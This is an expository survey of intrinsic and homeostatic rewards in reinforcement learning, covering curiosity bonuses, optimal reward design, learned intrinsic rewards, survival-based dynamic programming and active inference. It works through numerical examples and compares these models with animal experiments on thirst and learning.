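Curiosity is easier to measure in an artificial agent than a need for achievement, because a designer can record where the agent has been and what it predicted. In a model of curiosity, the internal state h holds knowledge instead of bodily needs. Aubret and colleagues define an extrinsic reward as one that comes from a fixed function that ignores the agent's earlier experience. An intrinsic reward comes from comparing information, such as a new observation with earlier ones, so the agent can receive a different reward each time it visits the same place.

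### Three ways to reward curiosity

The simplest curiosity reward depends on how many times the agent has visited a place. If N is that number, including the current visit, a common bonus is 1/√N. The first visit earns 1, the second 0.71, the third 0.58 and the tenth 0.32. A stricter version gives 1 for the first visit and nothing afterward.

For a second kind of reward, prediction error, the agent learns a model to predict its next observation and is rewarded by the size of the model's error. A third kind, information gain, is the amount by which an observation reduces the agent's uncertainty about how the world works.

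Rewards for prediction error and information gain differ when the world is noisy. Suppose a screen turns black or white at random, with a bias the agent doesn't know. If the two colors are equally likely, the best prediction is always one half, and the squared error is 0.25 every time. Information gain, however, falls as the agent learns the bias. If the agent starts out thinking every bias is equally likely, it expects to learn 0.28 bits about the bias from the first observation, 0.20 from the second and 0.15 from the third. An agent rewarded for prediction error may therefore keep watching the screen, which researchers call the noisy TV problem, while an agent rewarded for information gain eventually loses interest.

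Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, prove that information gain shrinks to zero as the agent's beliefs approach the truth, provided its initial beliefs don't rule the truth out. They don't prove this for prediction error. Calculating information gain exactly takes a lot of computation for large models, and rewarding improvement in prediction takes less. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) tested this alternative in *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which points are rare. The intrinsic reward faded as the agent ran out of new things to learn and rose sharply when it entered an unseen region. The agent reached a meaningful score within 20 million steps, while the other methods needed over 40 million to reach a similar one.

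Researchers have also used count-based rewards with language models. *Count Counts* (2025) adds such a reward to the training of reasoning models, but filters it and scales it down because a bonus on nearly every step can lead to aimless exploration.

### Why the reward seems to drift

All these rewards change while the external state stays the same. Consider an animal in a hall with one room on the left and one on the right. It earns a reward of 1 the first time it enters each room, and it has time for two trips. If its policy depends only on the external state x, it must choose between the rooms with the same probabilities on both trips. Always going left earns 1, and choosing at random earns 1.5 on average. An animal that knows which room it has visited can go to the other one and earn 2.

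In *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration*, Mutti, De Santi and Restelli (2022) study an agent that should spread its visits across states as evenly as possible within a single run. They prove that some deterministic policy that uses the history achieves the best result, while policies that use only the current state generally fall short.

The drift also makes learning harder. Suppose a Q-learner ignores the future, starts with an estimate of 0 and moves halfway toward each new reward. After one, two and three visits to a place, the learner's estimates are 0.50, 0.60 and 0.59, but the next visits will earn 0.71, 0.58 and 0.50. The estimate is too low after the first visit and too high from the second visit on. Morere and Ramos (2020) point out in *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL* that old bonuses persist in the value estimates this way, so agents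 explore too much and can get stuck moving back and forth between neighbouring states.

Their solution is to learn two value functions, Q for the task and U for exploration, and choose actions by Q + κU. The designer can change κ during learning or set it to zero to stop exploration at once. Separating the two functions protects the task values from the drift, but the target for U still changes as the agent learns.

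### Adding the record to the state

Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth (2023), in *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives*, remove the drift by showing the agent what the bonus depends on. Their method, SOFE, adds the bonus's sufficient statistics to the state, meaning a summary of the past that contains everything needed to compute the bonus. The program already has these numbers because it uses them to calculate the reward. They apply the method to three kinds of bonus:

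| Bonus | Added to the state | Update after each step |
|---|---|---|
| Visit counts, such as 1/√N | The count for every place | Add 1 for the place just reached |
| E3B, equal to ψᵀC⁻¹ψ | The matrix C | Add ψψᵀ |
| Surprise, equal to −log p(s′) | The mean and variance of past states | Adjust both for the new state |

E3B is a method for worlds with too many states to count, such as those an agent sees as images. A neural network turns each observation into a short list of numbers, ψ. The matrix C describes an ellipsoid that stretches furthest in the directions ψ has pointed most often, and the bonus is large when ψ points in a rare direction. If ψ only marks which of a few places the agent is in, C becomes a table of visit counts.

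The repair works only if the statistics meet the usual condition on h, that their new values depend only on their current values and the latest transition. Counts meet this condition, but a mean alone does not, because the effect of a new observation depends on how many came before. A new value of 10 raises a mean of 4 to 7 if the mean came from one observation, but only to 5 if it came from five. Creus Castanyer and colleagues give their agents the mean and standard deviation, so strictly the state also needs the number of observations.

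E3B has a similar gap. Creus Castanyer and colleagues treat C as the only part of the bonus that changes, but the network that produces ψ can also change during training. The problem is worse for prediction-error rewards, which depend on every weight in the predictive model. A complete h would have to include all those weights and anything else the training procedure uses to update them.

Even a simple record greatly increases the number of states. In a world with ten places, recording which ones the agent has visited turns 10 states into 5,120. A maze of 32 by 32 squares has up to 1,024 places and therefore about 10³⁰⁸ possible records. No agent could learn a separate value for each, but Creus Castanyer and colleagues expect a neural network to generalise across records more easily than it can follow a reward that changes over time.

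Adding the record makes the problem well defined, but not easy to solve. Mutti and colleagues also prove that finding the best history-dependent policy for their problem is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known and most researchers expect that none exists. In *Submodular Reinforcement Learning*, Prajapat, Mutný and colleagues (2023) study rewards that fall after visits to similar states, and show that even coming close to the best policy is hard in general, including in small worlds.

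### Does the larger state help?

In SOFE's maze experiments, agents with the same bonus generally explored more of the map when they could see the counts. One maze had a goal that took 75 coordinated actions to reach, and agents without a bonus never reached it in training. Three of the learning algorithms came close to the best possible score there, but only with both the bonus and the counts.

Another test shows that the agents used the record. Creus Castanyer and colleagues changed only h, giving trained agents a false record in which every place but one had already been visited, and the agents headed for the remaining place.

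They also compared SOFE with DeRL, which trains separate policies for exploring and for doing the task. The test was DeepSea, a grid in which the agent moves down one row per step and earns 1 only if it goes right every time. On the largest grid, with 30 rows, random moves succeed about once in a billion attempts. These are the average scores when both methods used the DQN learning algorithm:

| Rows | DeRL | SOFE |
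|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| 14 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| 20 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| 24 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| 30 | 0.10 | 0.42 |

SOFE did better on the three hardest grids, though its scores on the largest had a standard deviation of 0.33. It did not have this advantage with the other two algorithms. With PPO on 24 rows, for example, SOFE scored 0.07 and DeRL 0.63. The maze results are better evidence for adding the record, because they compare agents that have the same bonus and differ only in whether they see the counts.

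An agent with memory could in principle keep its own count of visits, but in the SOFE mazes, agents with a recurrent memory still did better when they received the counts directly. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, gave the same E3B bonus to agents with different kinds of memory. In one task, the agent had to find an invisible path, and each wrong step sent it back to the start. The bonus raised the success rate from 17% to 63% for the agent with the most effective memory and from 14% to 18% for a simpler recurrent agent, but lowered it from 6% to zero for an agent with no memory. These results show that visiting new places is of little use to an agent that can't retain what it finds there, but they don't show how much of the benefit came from keeping track of the bonus, because the task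 itself requires remembering the path.

### Beliefs as part of the state

In a Bayes-adaptive MDP, the agent doesn't know which of several possible MDPs it is in, so its state combines its external state with everything it has observed so far. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) use the full history in *BAMDP Shaping*, while Caron and colleagues use the agent's current beliefs, which summarise that history. Bayes' rule updates the beliefs using only the old beliefs and the new data, so the external state and beliefs together are Markov.

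Lidayan and colleagues illustrate this with a caterpillar that hatches on a weed, where each meal is worth 21. Moving to a nearby bush costs 5. The bush is usually empty but has a 10% chance of offering better food. Suppose a meal from a good bush is worth 100, the trip back also costs 5, and the caterpillar must spend one step at the bush to find out whether it has food. At γ = 0.9, staying on the weed is worth 210 and checking the bush is worth about 219, because the caterpillar can return if it finds nothing. At γ = 0.8, staying is worth 105 and checking is worth about 81.

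At γ = 0.9, the caterpillar checks the bush without any reward for curiosity because it can foresee how what it learns would improve its later choices. Knowledge is a form of memory in this model, since changing the caterpillar's beliefs alters what it expects from a meal but not what the meal is worth. With a curiosity bonus, however, changing that memory changes the reward. Caron and colleagues add such a bonus to the Bayes-adaptive model by defining an intrinsic reward on beliefs.

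Planning through every possible course of learning is rarely practical, so designers use bonuses instead. Lidayan and colleagues divide the value of a state into the value the agent would assign to its situation before learning anything and the value its information has added. A bonus helps when it tracks one of these. Watching a noisy TV produces many surprises, but the information adds no value because it never helps the agent get more reward.

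They also extend the theorem on reward shaping from states to histories. For any function Φ of the history, adding a bonus of γΦ(new history) − Φ(old history) never changes which way of learning is best overall. If Φ also has an upper limit and never decreases, the best policy under the combined reward eventually comes arbitrarily close to the best policy for the task.

In one test, an agent with γ = 0.9 faced 100 levers, one of which paid 10. The potential Φ was the number of different levers it had tried. After ten levers, trying a new one earns a bonus of −0.1 and repeating an old one earns a bonus of −1, so the agent prefers new levers. Once it has tried them all, every pull earns the same bonus of −10, so the bonus no longer affects its choices. The agent tried more levers than an agent without a bonus and still settled on the paying lever. Another agent received a bonus for varied behaviour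 that didn't have this form, and it kept switching between the paying lever and the others.

### Rewards that miss the informative action

Even an agent that maximises its curiosity reward perfectly may avoid the most informative thing it could do. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, demonstrate this with a machine whose alarm either rings once, after an unknown delay, or never rings. At the start the agent makes a permanent choice:

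- Inspecting reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, but the machine's display then stays off.
- Playing keeps the display on. It responds to buttons with digits and random colours, according to a rule the agent already knows.

The agent can hear the alarm whether it inspects or plays. An agent that inspects loses nothing of value, because it knows the display's rule and could generate similar digits and colours itself. But if it plays, it can't recover the answer it skipped, because the alarm could still ring later, however long it has been silent.

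Three common rewards nevertheless favour playing:

- A count-based bonus favours it because the display produces a variety of observations, while an inspecting agent sees almost nothing but zeros. Over 100 steps, the inspector can earn at most about 20.6, and an agent that keeps pressing the right button earns at least 25.2. Viteri and colleagues prove that every best policy skips inspection when the agent maximises its total over any fixed period of 64 steps or more.
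- A prediction-error reward favours it because the random colours remain surprising forever. This holds for every discount factor between 0 and 1.
- Empowerment, which rewards the agent for how much its actions can influence what it observes, favours it because the buttons control the digits. The active display is worth one bit every other step, and a blank display is worth nothing.

Rewards based on changes in belief do better. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the alarm will never ring, a 25% chance that it will ring at the first opportunity, a 12.5% chance that it will ring at the second, and so on. Inspecting gains 1 bit immediately, then an average of 0.5 and 0.25 bits at the next two opportunities for the alarm. Playing gains nothing at first, then 0.81 and 0.49 bits. Because inspecting brings the information sooner, its discounted information gain is higher at every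 discount factor between 0 and 1. Inspecting also earns more under three other measures of belief change: the Brier reward, which squares the changes in probability, the absolute reward, which adds up the sizes of those changes, and the Hellinger reward, which uses changes in the square roots of the probabilities.

Without discounting, information gain no longer distinguishes between the two choices, because both eventually earn 2 bits on average. The Brier reward is also the same for both. On average, information gain equals the fall in the agent's uncertainty, so it works like drive reduction with uncertainty as the drive. Without discounting, the total reward therefore depends only on the agent's uncertainty at the beginning and the end.

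That property is useful in another of Viteri and colleagues' examples, where an agent can learn four unknown bits at once or three of them one at a time. The absolute reward gives 1.875 for the four bits and a total of 3 for the three, so the agent prefers to learn less, as it does with the Hellinger reward. Information gain gives 4 and 3, and the Brier reward also favours learning all four. Learning the same thing in smaller steps can increase the agent's total absolute or Hellinger reward, but not its total information gain.

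The ties in the alarm example require infinitely many possible delays. If the agent considers only finitely many worlds and gives each a nonzero probability, undiscounted information gain and the Brier reward always favour a policy that yields strictly better evidence. Viteri and colleagues also construct a score with this property for any set of worlds, but prove that no algorithm can compute the score in general.

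How much an agent loses by skipping inspection depends on how its policy is judged. Viteri and colleagues judge a policy by the world in which it does worst, and there is always some possible delay longer than the agent has waited. By its own beliefs, however, an agent that has heard nothing at ten opportunities is already 99.9% sure that the alarm will never ring. Their results also concern perfect maximisers, and an agent that is still learning might inspect by accident. But they show that better optimisation alone would not fix these rewards, because a better optimiser would skip inspection more reliably.

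### Stress, curiosity and confidence

Some models summarise recent experience in a few numbers named after emotions. Tiwari (2025), in *Emotion-Inspired Learning Signals (EILS)*, adds three to an agent:

- Stress is a running average of unpleasant surprises, meaning rewards that turn out worse than the agent's value estimates predicted.
- Curiosity is a running average of errors in predicting the next state.
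- Confidence is 1/(1 + v), where v is the variance of the agent's value estimates over the last 50 steps.

Stress raises the learning rate to as much as six times its base value, low curiosity makes the agent act more randomly, and high confidence limits how far each update can change the policy. None of these internal states enters the reward. In the terms used for hunger and memory, they control learning and do not represent what the agent wants.

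The update for stress is σ′ = 0.95σ + 0.05e, where e is the size of the latest unpleasant surprise, or zero if there was none. This update uses only the old stress level and the new error, and curiosity works the same way. However, the errors depend on the agent's value estimates and predictive model, which change as it learns, so predicting its next stress level also requires knowing what it has learned so far.

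Confidence fails the Markov condition more directly. The current confidence and the new estimate are not enough to determine the next confidence, because it also depends on the oldest estimate, which the sliding window drops at each step. With a window of three steps instead of 50, suppose one agent's last three value estimates are 1, 5 and 3, and another's are 5, 1 and 3. Both have a confidence of 0.27. If the next estimate is 5 for both, the first agent's window becomes 5, 3, 5 and its confidence rises to 0.53, while the second agent's becomes 1, 3, 5 and its confidence stays at 0.27.

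Putting the whole window into h solves this, since each update then adds the newest value and removes the oldest, but it requires storing 50 numbers instead of one. Replacing the window with running averages of the estimate and of its square takes less storage. Together these averages give a variance, and each can be updated from its current value and the newest estimate.

Tiwari tested the agent on balancing a pole on a cart, and after 500 episodes tripled the gravity and doubled the pole's mass. The EILS agent recovered in 45 episodes, while an ordinary PPO agent never did. But the PPO agent's learning rate had by then fallen to about a thirtieth of its starting value, so it could hardly learn anything new. A version of EILS without the stress adjustment also failed, which suggests that the higher learning rate mattered. Tiwari doesn't report results for an agent with a constant learning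 rate, which would be the natural comparison. The results table also lists a recovery time of over 800 episodes for another agent, although only 500 of the 1,000 episodes in each run remained after the change.

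## Why give an agent internal rewards, and how should they be chosen?

Evolution favours animals that leave descendants, but animals act on more immediate needs such as thirst. The designer of an artificial agent faces a similar gap when the agent's final objective is remote from its individual actions. Rewards for drinking or exploring could help by encouraging useful intermediate steps. Choosing these rewards without guesswork requires a standard outside the rewards, and researchers have used evolutionary fitness, survival, and the range of conditions in which an organism normally lives.

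### Searching for the best reward

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, treat the choice of reward as a search problem. They start with a learning agent, a set R of rewards it could learn from, a range of environments it might be born into, and a fitness function F that scores its whole life. The optimal reward r\* is the one with the highest expected fitness:

r\* = argmax E[F(life of the agent with reward r)], over all r in R

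E averages over the environments and the chance events within each life. The agent learns only from r and never receives F. If R includes a reward that copies fitness, the optimal reward does at least as well as that copy and may do better.

Their first experiment shows how a reward for drinking can emerge even when only eating adds to fitness. The agent lives for 75,000 steps on a 6-by-6 grid divided by walls into four rooms. One corner has food and another has water, and their locations vary from one life to the next. Eating relieves hunger for a single step, and fitness is the number of steps on which the agent isn't hungry. The agent can't eat while it's thirsty, and after a drink, thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 on each step.

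The agent uses Q-learning and can see its position, hunger and thirst. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 rewards that depended only on hunger and thirst. This was the best:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent is hungry nearly all the time, so the top row matters most. In that row, thirst lowers the reward by a further 0.04 per step. The odd-looking value of 1.0 rarely applies, because thirst would have to return just as the agent eats. Every reward that beat the best reward copied from fitness included a penalty for thirst, and only a narrow range of penalties did well. Under some other rewards, the agent spent far more time not thirsty but ate too little.

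Q-learning could in principle discover the value of water without this penalty, because drinking makes eating possible, but that takes time. Water is useful in every environment, so a built-in reward spares each new agent from learning that water is valuable, though the agent still has to learn where the water is.

Part of the result comes from the learning algorithm, though. The agent's Q-values start near zero, so a small negative reward for being hungry makes familiar actions look worse than untried ones and encourages exploration. A reward that is positive after eating and zero otherwise lacks this effect, and it did very poorly. The numbers in the table therefore reflect both how useful water is and what makes this learner explore, and they don't predict how strong an animal's thirst should be.

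### Play and persistent exploration

A second experiment produced something like play. Each of two boxes contains food while it is closed. When the agent opens a box, it has one step to eat before the food escapes, and the open box then closes with a probability of 0.1 per step. In one version, there was no food for the first 10,000 of the agent's 20,000 steps. The best of 54,000 rewards gave −0.01 for being hungry while one box was half-open, and −0.05 for being hungry otherwise. Agents with this reward practised opening boxes during the first half of life, so they were ready when food appeared. Agents whose reward copied fitness had to learn to use the boxes after food appeared.

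Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, describe the boxes again and add an experiment in which the best reward depends on the agent's own record. A simulated bird searches three dead-end corridors for a worm, which it can see only from the same square. When it eats the worm, another appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird plans with a learned model that treats its current observation as a complete state. The observation doesn't include where the bird has already looked, so the model keeps predicting worms in places where the bird found them before. The reward has two parts:

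r = β₁ · (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β₂ · (1 − 1/c)

Here c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place. It is an internal state, like the visit counts in models of curiosity. The best weights were 0.147 for eating and 0.989 for doing something the bird hadn't done recently. Over 10,000 steps, birds with these weights ate about 409 worms on average, while birds that moved at random ate 61. Birds rewarded only for eating got stuck and ate about one worm.

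Sutton and Barto advise designers to use reward to tell an agent what to achieve, not how to achieve it. Singh and colleagues agree with this advice when a person writes the reward by hand, because agents often learn to collect rewards for subgoals without reaching the goal. Their own rewards came from an extensive search that evaluated each one by fitness.

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) notes that practitioners have struggled to write good rewards by hand even for the small world of food and water. In its study, 11 people chose between rewards. Giving them a score for how well each reward matched human preferences over samples of behaviour raised their rate of choosing an effective reward by 41%.

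### Compensating for a limited agent

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) argue in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* that a separate internal reward helps because real agents have limits, such as too little memory or foresight. They conjecture that an agent without limits would not benefit. An agent that already achieves the highest possible expected fitness can't gain from a different reward.

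They tested this in the worm task by letting the bird see the worm from anywhere but limiting how many steps ahead it could plan. Getting a worm required looking up to eight steps ahead. With a planning depth of eight or more, no internal reward did better than the reward for eating. At a depth of zero, the bird acted at random whatever its reward. At depths in between, the best internal reward helped considerably, in some cases as much as two extra steps of planning.

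When the worm was hidden, a bird that remembered where it had looked caught 0.115 worms per step over a long run. A bird without this memory caught 0.075 with the best internal reward and almost none with the reward for eating. The internal reward made up for nearly two-thirds of what the bird lost by forgetting, but adding the memory, where a designer can, works better.

Agents with different limits need different rewards. In another of Sorg and colleagues' tasks, the bird couldn't tell apart two squares in a dark room. It kept entering and leaving on the same side because its model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other. When the bird was penalized for visiting places where its model kept making errors, it went around the room instead. Its catch rose from 0.014 to 0.090 worms per step, nearly the most that any bird avoiding the room could achieve. The same reward worked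 when the obstacle was a fan whose wind the bird's model couldn't represent. There the bird caught 0.078 worms per step, compared with 0.081 under a reward chosen for that task and 0.034 under the reward for eating. This suggests that rewards can transfer between tasks, although these two are very similar.

Reward shaping wouldn't help the bird, because it leaves the best policy unchanged, and the best policy according to the bird's faulty model gets it stuck.

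The economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, whom Singh and colleagues quote, made a similar argument about human desires. If people fully understood how the world works, they would reproduce most successfully by wanting only to have as many descendants as possible. Since they don't, they do better if they also want food and sex. On this view, internal rewards should matter less as an agent's memory, planning and learning improve.

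### Learning the reward

Testing thousands of rewards one by one works only in small problems. A faster method is to start with any reward and repeatedly make small changes that raise fitness. Researchers used a gradient method of this kind, which Barto (2010) co-developed, to find high-performing rewards for the hunger-and-thirst and boxes tasks from random starting points.

Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, adjust the reward while the agent is still learning. A neural network with settings η produces the intrinsic reward, and another with settings θ produces the policy. In each round, the program:

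1. changes θ to increase the sum of task reward and intrinsic reward, which gives new settings θ′;
2. calculates how a small change in η would have altered θ′, and how that would have affected the task reward;
3. changes η in the direction that increases the task reward alone.

The second step uses the chain rule, ∇_η J = ∇_θ′ J · ∇_η θ′, where J is the expected total task reward. The intrinsic reward affects J only through what the agent learns from it.

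In 15 Atari games, agents with a learned intrinsic reward did better than standard A2C agents in every game, and by more than 10% in nine. But Zheng and colleagues searched over two extra settings for their own agents and reported the best results, while the standard agents kept their default settings. Some of the advantage may therefore come from tuning. In a second test, they used five simulated robots that received task reward only every 20 steps, and they didn't tune settings for each task. The learned reward improved performance on four of the robots and reduced it on the fifth, a four-legged one called Ant. On three of the five, agents did about as well when they trained on the intrinsic reward alone, so that reward must have captured much of what the task required.

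In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019) returned to the original question of which reward is best over an agent's whole life. Each new agent starts with a random policy, and only the reward function carries over from earlier lives. In one task, the agent has to find an invisible goal that stays in the same place for 200 attempts. The learned reward encouraged the agent to visit new places until it found the goal, and then to keep returning there. Hand-written curiosity bonuses also encouraged exploration, but they kept distracting the agent after it had found the goal.

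In another task, two objects swapped values every 250 attempts. The learned reward turned negative shortly before each swap, which weakened the agent's habits in time for the change. Rewards like these have to depend on the agent's history, and they worked much less well when Zheng and colleagues let them depend only on the current step.

A reward passes on knowledge indirectly because each new agent has to learn from it. In the same experiments, passing on a trained policy worked better than passing on the learned reward when new agents had the same controls. The policy did poorly when the controls were reversed, but the reward still worked because it depended on where the agent went and not on which action took it there. The reward also helped agents that used Q-learning, although the program had developed it with a different learning algorithm.

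Designers have since applied the same principle outside games. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (2025) uses evolutionary search to find programs that score how interesting a new mathematical object is. The search evaluates each program by the long-term task reward that results from following its scores.

### The worth of food to a survivor

Behavioural ecologists can calculate what food is worth without simulating a learner. In the 1980s, John McNamara and Alasdair Houston, and also Marc Mangel and Colin Clark, developed what is now called state-dependent dynamic programming. The internal state h is the animal's energy reserve, and the only reward comes at the end, for example 1 if the animal survives the winter and 0 if it doesn't. Let Vₜ(h) be the best achievable chance of surviving with t days left. It follows from the values one day closer to the end:

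Vₜ(h) = maxₐ E[Vₜ₋₁(h′)]

This is the Bellman equation with no discounting and no reward before the last day.

Suppose an animal can store up to three units of energy, uses one per day, and starves when it has none left. It can rest safely or go out to look for food. If it goes out, there is a 10% chance that a predator kills it. If it survives, it has a 60% chance of finding two units of food and a 40% chance of finding nothing.

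With one day left, an animal that has one unit starves if it rests, and survives with probability 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 if it forages. An animal with two units can rest and is sure to survive. Now consider an animal with two units and two days left. If it rests, it will have one unit with one day left, which is worth 0.54. If it forages, its chance of survival is 0.9 × (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.54) ≈ 0.73, so it should forage. Continuing in the same way gives:

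| Energy reserve | 1 day left | 2 days left | 3 days left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 0.54 (forage) | 0.54 (forage) | 0.40 (forage) |
| 2 units | 1.00 (rest) | 0.73 (forage) | 0.73 (forage) |
| 3 units | 1.00 (rest) | 1.00 (rest) | 0.80 (forage) |

The value of an extra unit of food is the difference between two rows. With one day left, it is worth 0.46 to an animal with one unit and nothing to an animal with two. With two days left, it is worth 0.19 to the first animal and 0.27 to the second, because a third unit lets the second animal stay safely at home until the end. More food can therefore be worth more to the better-fed animal. Keramati and Gutkin's drive function rules this out for a single need below its set point, since their exponents make each unit worth less as the deficit shrinks. (Patterns like this also lead these models to predict when a foraging animal should take risks.)

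The survival values can provide an internal reward if the animal's reward each day is the change in its chance of survival. With two units and two days left, the expected reward is 0 for foraging and 0.54 − 0.73 = −0.19 for resting. The best action always has an expected reward of zero and every worse action has a negative one, so an animal that looked only one day ahead would still choose correctly. This is a form of drive reduction in which the drive is the chance of dying, 1 − V. This drive depends on the date as well as the reserve, and it has no exponents for the modeller to choose.

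This method is hard to use because it requires solving the whole problem first. The calculation assumes that the odds of finding food and meeting predators are known, and each additional need multiplies the number of states. Natural selection might have produced a rough solution by favouring animals whose hunger rose and fell with their risk of dying, but the mathematics doesn't show that it did.

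### Drive as surprise

Another approach derives drive from how often an organism is in each condition. Keramati and Gutkin propose that, once evolution has settled on a range of viable internal states, the probability of each state is proportional to e^(−D(h)). Taking logarithms gives

−ln p(h) = D(h) + constant

The left side is called surprise, and it is large for states that such an organism is rarely in. Drive therefore equals surprise up to a constant, which cancels when the reward is a difference in drive. For example, if drive is the square of a food deficit, a deficit of 2 is e⁴ ≈ 55 times less likely than no deficit. Eating one unit at a deficit of 2 earns a reward of 3, so it moves the animal to a state e³ ≈ 20 times more likely.

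This suggests measuring drive by recording how often healthy animals have each level of blood sugar. But those frequencies depend on the animals' surroundings as well as their needs. Most animals are hungry during a long famine, and a modeller who used records from that time would conclude that they seek hunger. The distribution has to describe the conditions in which the species can thrive, which again raises the question of who decides what those conditions are.

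Active inference, a theory that the neuroscientist Karl Friston and colleagues developed, makes such a distribution the basis of behaviour. The agent has a model of the world and a preferred distribution over what it will observe, and it chooses the plan with the lowest expected free energy. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) divides this quantity into expected value and expected information gain. With the sign reversed so that higher is better, a plan's score is

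score = E[ln p(o)] + expected information gain

Here p(o) is the preferred probability of an observation o. The first term favours typical, healthy conditions and the second favours finding things out, so one formula covers both hunger and curiosity.

If the agent can see its state and each action has only one possible result, the agent has no uncertainty to reduce. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022) shows that the discounted theory then reduces to an ordinary Bellman equation in which the reward is the log of the preferred probability of the next state. With Keramati and Gutkin's distribution, that reward is −D plus a constant. If the agent instead prefers all living states equally and can't return from death, it maximises survival, as in the ecologists' model.

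The theory departs from reward maximisation when results are uncertain. Suppose an agent's preferred distribution is 80% sated and 20% hungry. One food always leaves it sated, and another leaves it sated 80% of the time and hungry otherwise. An agent that maximises expected log preference chooses the reliable food, but an active inference agent chooses the other:

| | Expected log preference | Information gain | Score |
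|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable food | −0.22 | 0 | −0.22 |
| Unreliable food | −0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

The unreliable food produces exactly the preferred mixture of states. The agent also gets credit for learning whether the food worked, even though its own choice created that uncertainty. It would choose the reliable food if its preferred probability of being sated were above about 0.92. The sharpness of the preferred distribution therefore determines how much the agent will give up for information, much as κ does in Morere and Ramos's method. Doubling D can change how an active inference agent behaves, whereas a reward maximiser would act the same if every reward were doubled.

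Other assumptions lead to the opposite attitude to uncertainty. *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?* (2019) describes a version of active inference that favours informative and predictable observations, so an agent would avoid variable outcomes. Anyone testing active inference on animals therefore has to specify the version and the preferred distribution in advance.

The versions also differ in how well they plan. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020) prove in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* that the standard scheme can match the best reward-maximising actions when planning one step ahead, but not further. A newer, recursive scheme can match them over any finite number of steps. The recursive agent accounts for how it will respond to later observations, while the standard one compares sequences of actions fixed in advance.

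### Fitness, survival or a preferred distribution

All three approaches still need someone to define success. In the first experiment by Singh, Lewis and Barto, fitness was the number of steps without hunger, which is only a stand-in for reproduction. Survival also leaves out reproduction, although an ecologist can replace the final payoff with the expected number of offspring. A preferred distribution restricts the modeller least. In a finite world, a modeller can turn any reward r into a preferred distribution by making p proportional to e^r, so choosing the distribution leaves as much freedom as choosing the reward.

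They also explain thirst differently. An ecologist would add water to the animal's state and calculate its worth from its effect on survival. In active inference, the modeller can include a healthy level of water in the preferred distribution, but the preference for water is then an assumption. If the preferences concern only food, an agent with an accurate model will still drink, because it can foresee that drinking lets it eat. The ecologist's ideal animal also drinks because of what drinking leads to, so neither needs to find water rewarding in itself. The optimal reward framework explains why an animal might, because it models a learner that may not have time to discover why it needs water.

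## Do these models predict how animals and people behave?

Most of the evidence for homeostatic reinforcement learning consists of results that its supporters already knew when they modelled them. Reproducing a known result is easier than predicting a new one, because a modeller can adjust the assumptions until the model fits. A rival theory, incentive salience, made a prediction about rats and salt that later proved correct, but it doesn't explain how the rats produced the predicted behaviour.

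### Fits to earlier experiments

Keramati and Gutkin use a single drive function to reproduce several well-known patterns in animal behaviour. Rats work harder for a larger portion of food, and harder still when they are hungrier. Needs also compete, so animals short of calcium lose some of their appetite for phosphorus, and hunger suppresses sexual behaviour. However, Keramati and Gutkin restricted the function's exponents in order to get these effects.

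Learned tolerance to alcohol, which lowers body temperature, is a harder case. In 1980 Mansfield and Cunningham gave animals a daily injection of alcohol, always after a distinctive cue, and measured their temperature 30, 60, 90 and 120 minutes later. The animals cooled markedly on the first day, but the effect shrank and had disappeared by the eighth. On the ninth day they received the cue without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal. They had evidently learned to warm themselves in response to the cue. After four days of cues without alcohol, this response had weakened, and the next injection again lowered their temperature more.

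Keramati and Gutkin simulated 500 agents that could react to the cue by warming up or doing nothing. The alcohol arrived an hour later either way. Warming up led to a smaller total deviation from the set point, so the agents learned to do it, and they overheated when the alcohol didn't come. The simulation shows that drive reduction is enough to teach an animal when to use this response. It doesn't explain where the response comes from, because the modellers built in both the response and its time course. Theories of conditioning without a drive function can also explain why a cue for alcohol comes to trigger a reaction that counters the alcohol's effects.

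The other main fit is to a thirst experiment that David McFarland published in 1969. Thirsty birds first learned to peck a green key for water to drink. The green key then stopped working and a yellow key began to deliver water, by mouth for one group and through a tube into the stomach for the other. Both groups gradually stopped pecking the green key. The birds that could drink switched to the yellow key, pecked it more and more, and then slowed down as they filled up. The birds with the tube never took up pecking the yellow key, although each peck delivered the same amount of water.

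McFarland also varied how much of the water went to the mouth and how much to the stomach. The birds stopped after the same total amount, regardless of the split. Water in the mouth therefore rewarded pecking, while water from either route reduced thirst. Keramati and Gutkin's model reproduces both results because its reward depends on the sensed amount of water, while its internal state depends on the actual amount. It also explains the rise in pecking by learning and the fall by satiation. But Keramati and Gutkin set the sensed amount to zero for water delivered by tube, and this assumption accounts for most of the difference between the groups.

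### Can an animal learn from its stomach?

Later work on mice suggests that this value of zero is too simple. In *Dopamine subsystems that track internal states*, Grove, Gray and colleagues (2022) separated the taste of a fluid from its effect on the body and found that rehydration alone could produce robust learning. This learning required dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area of the midbrain. Many of these neurons became less active as the mice dehydrated and more active as they rehydrated.

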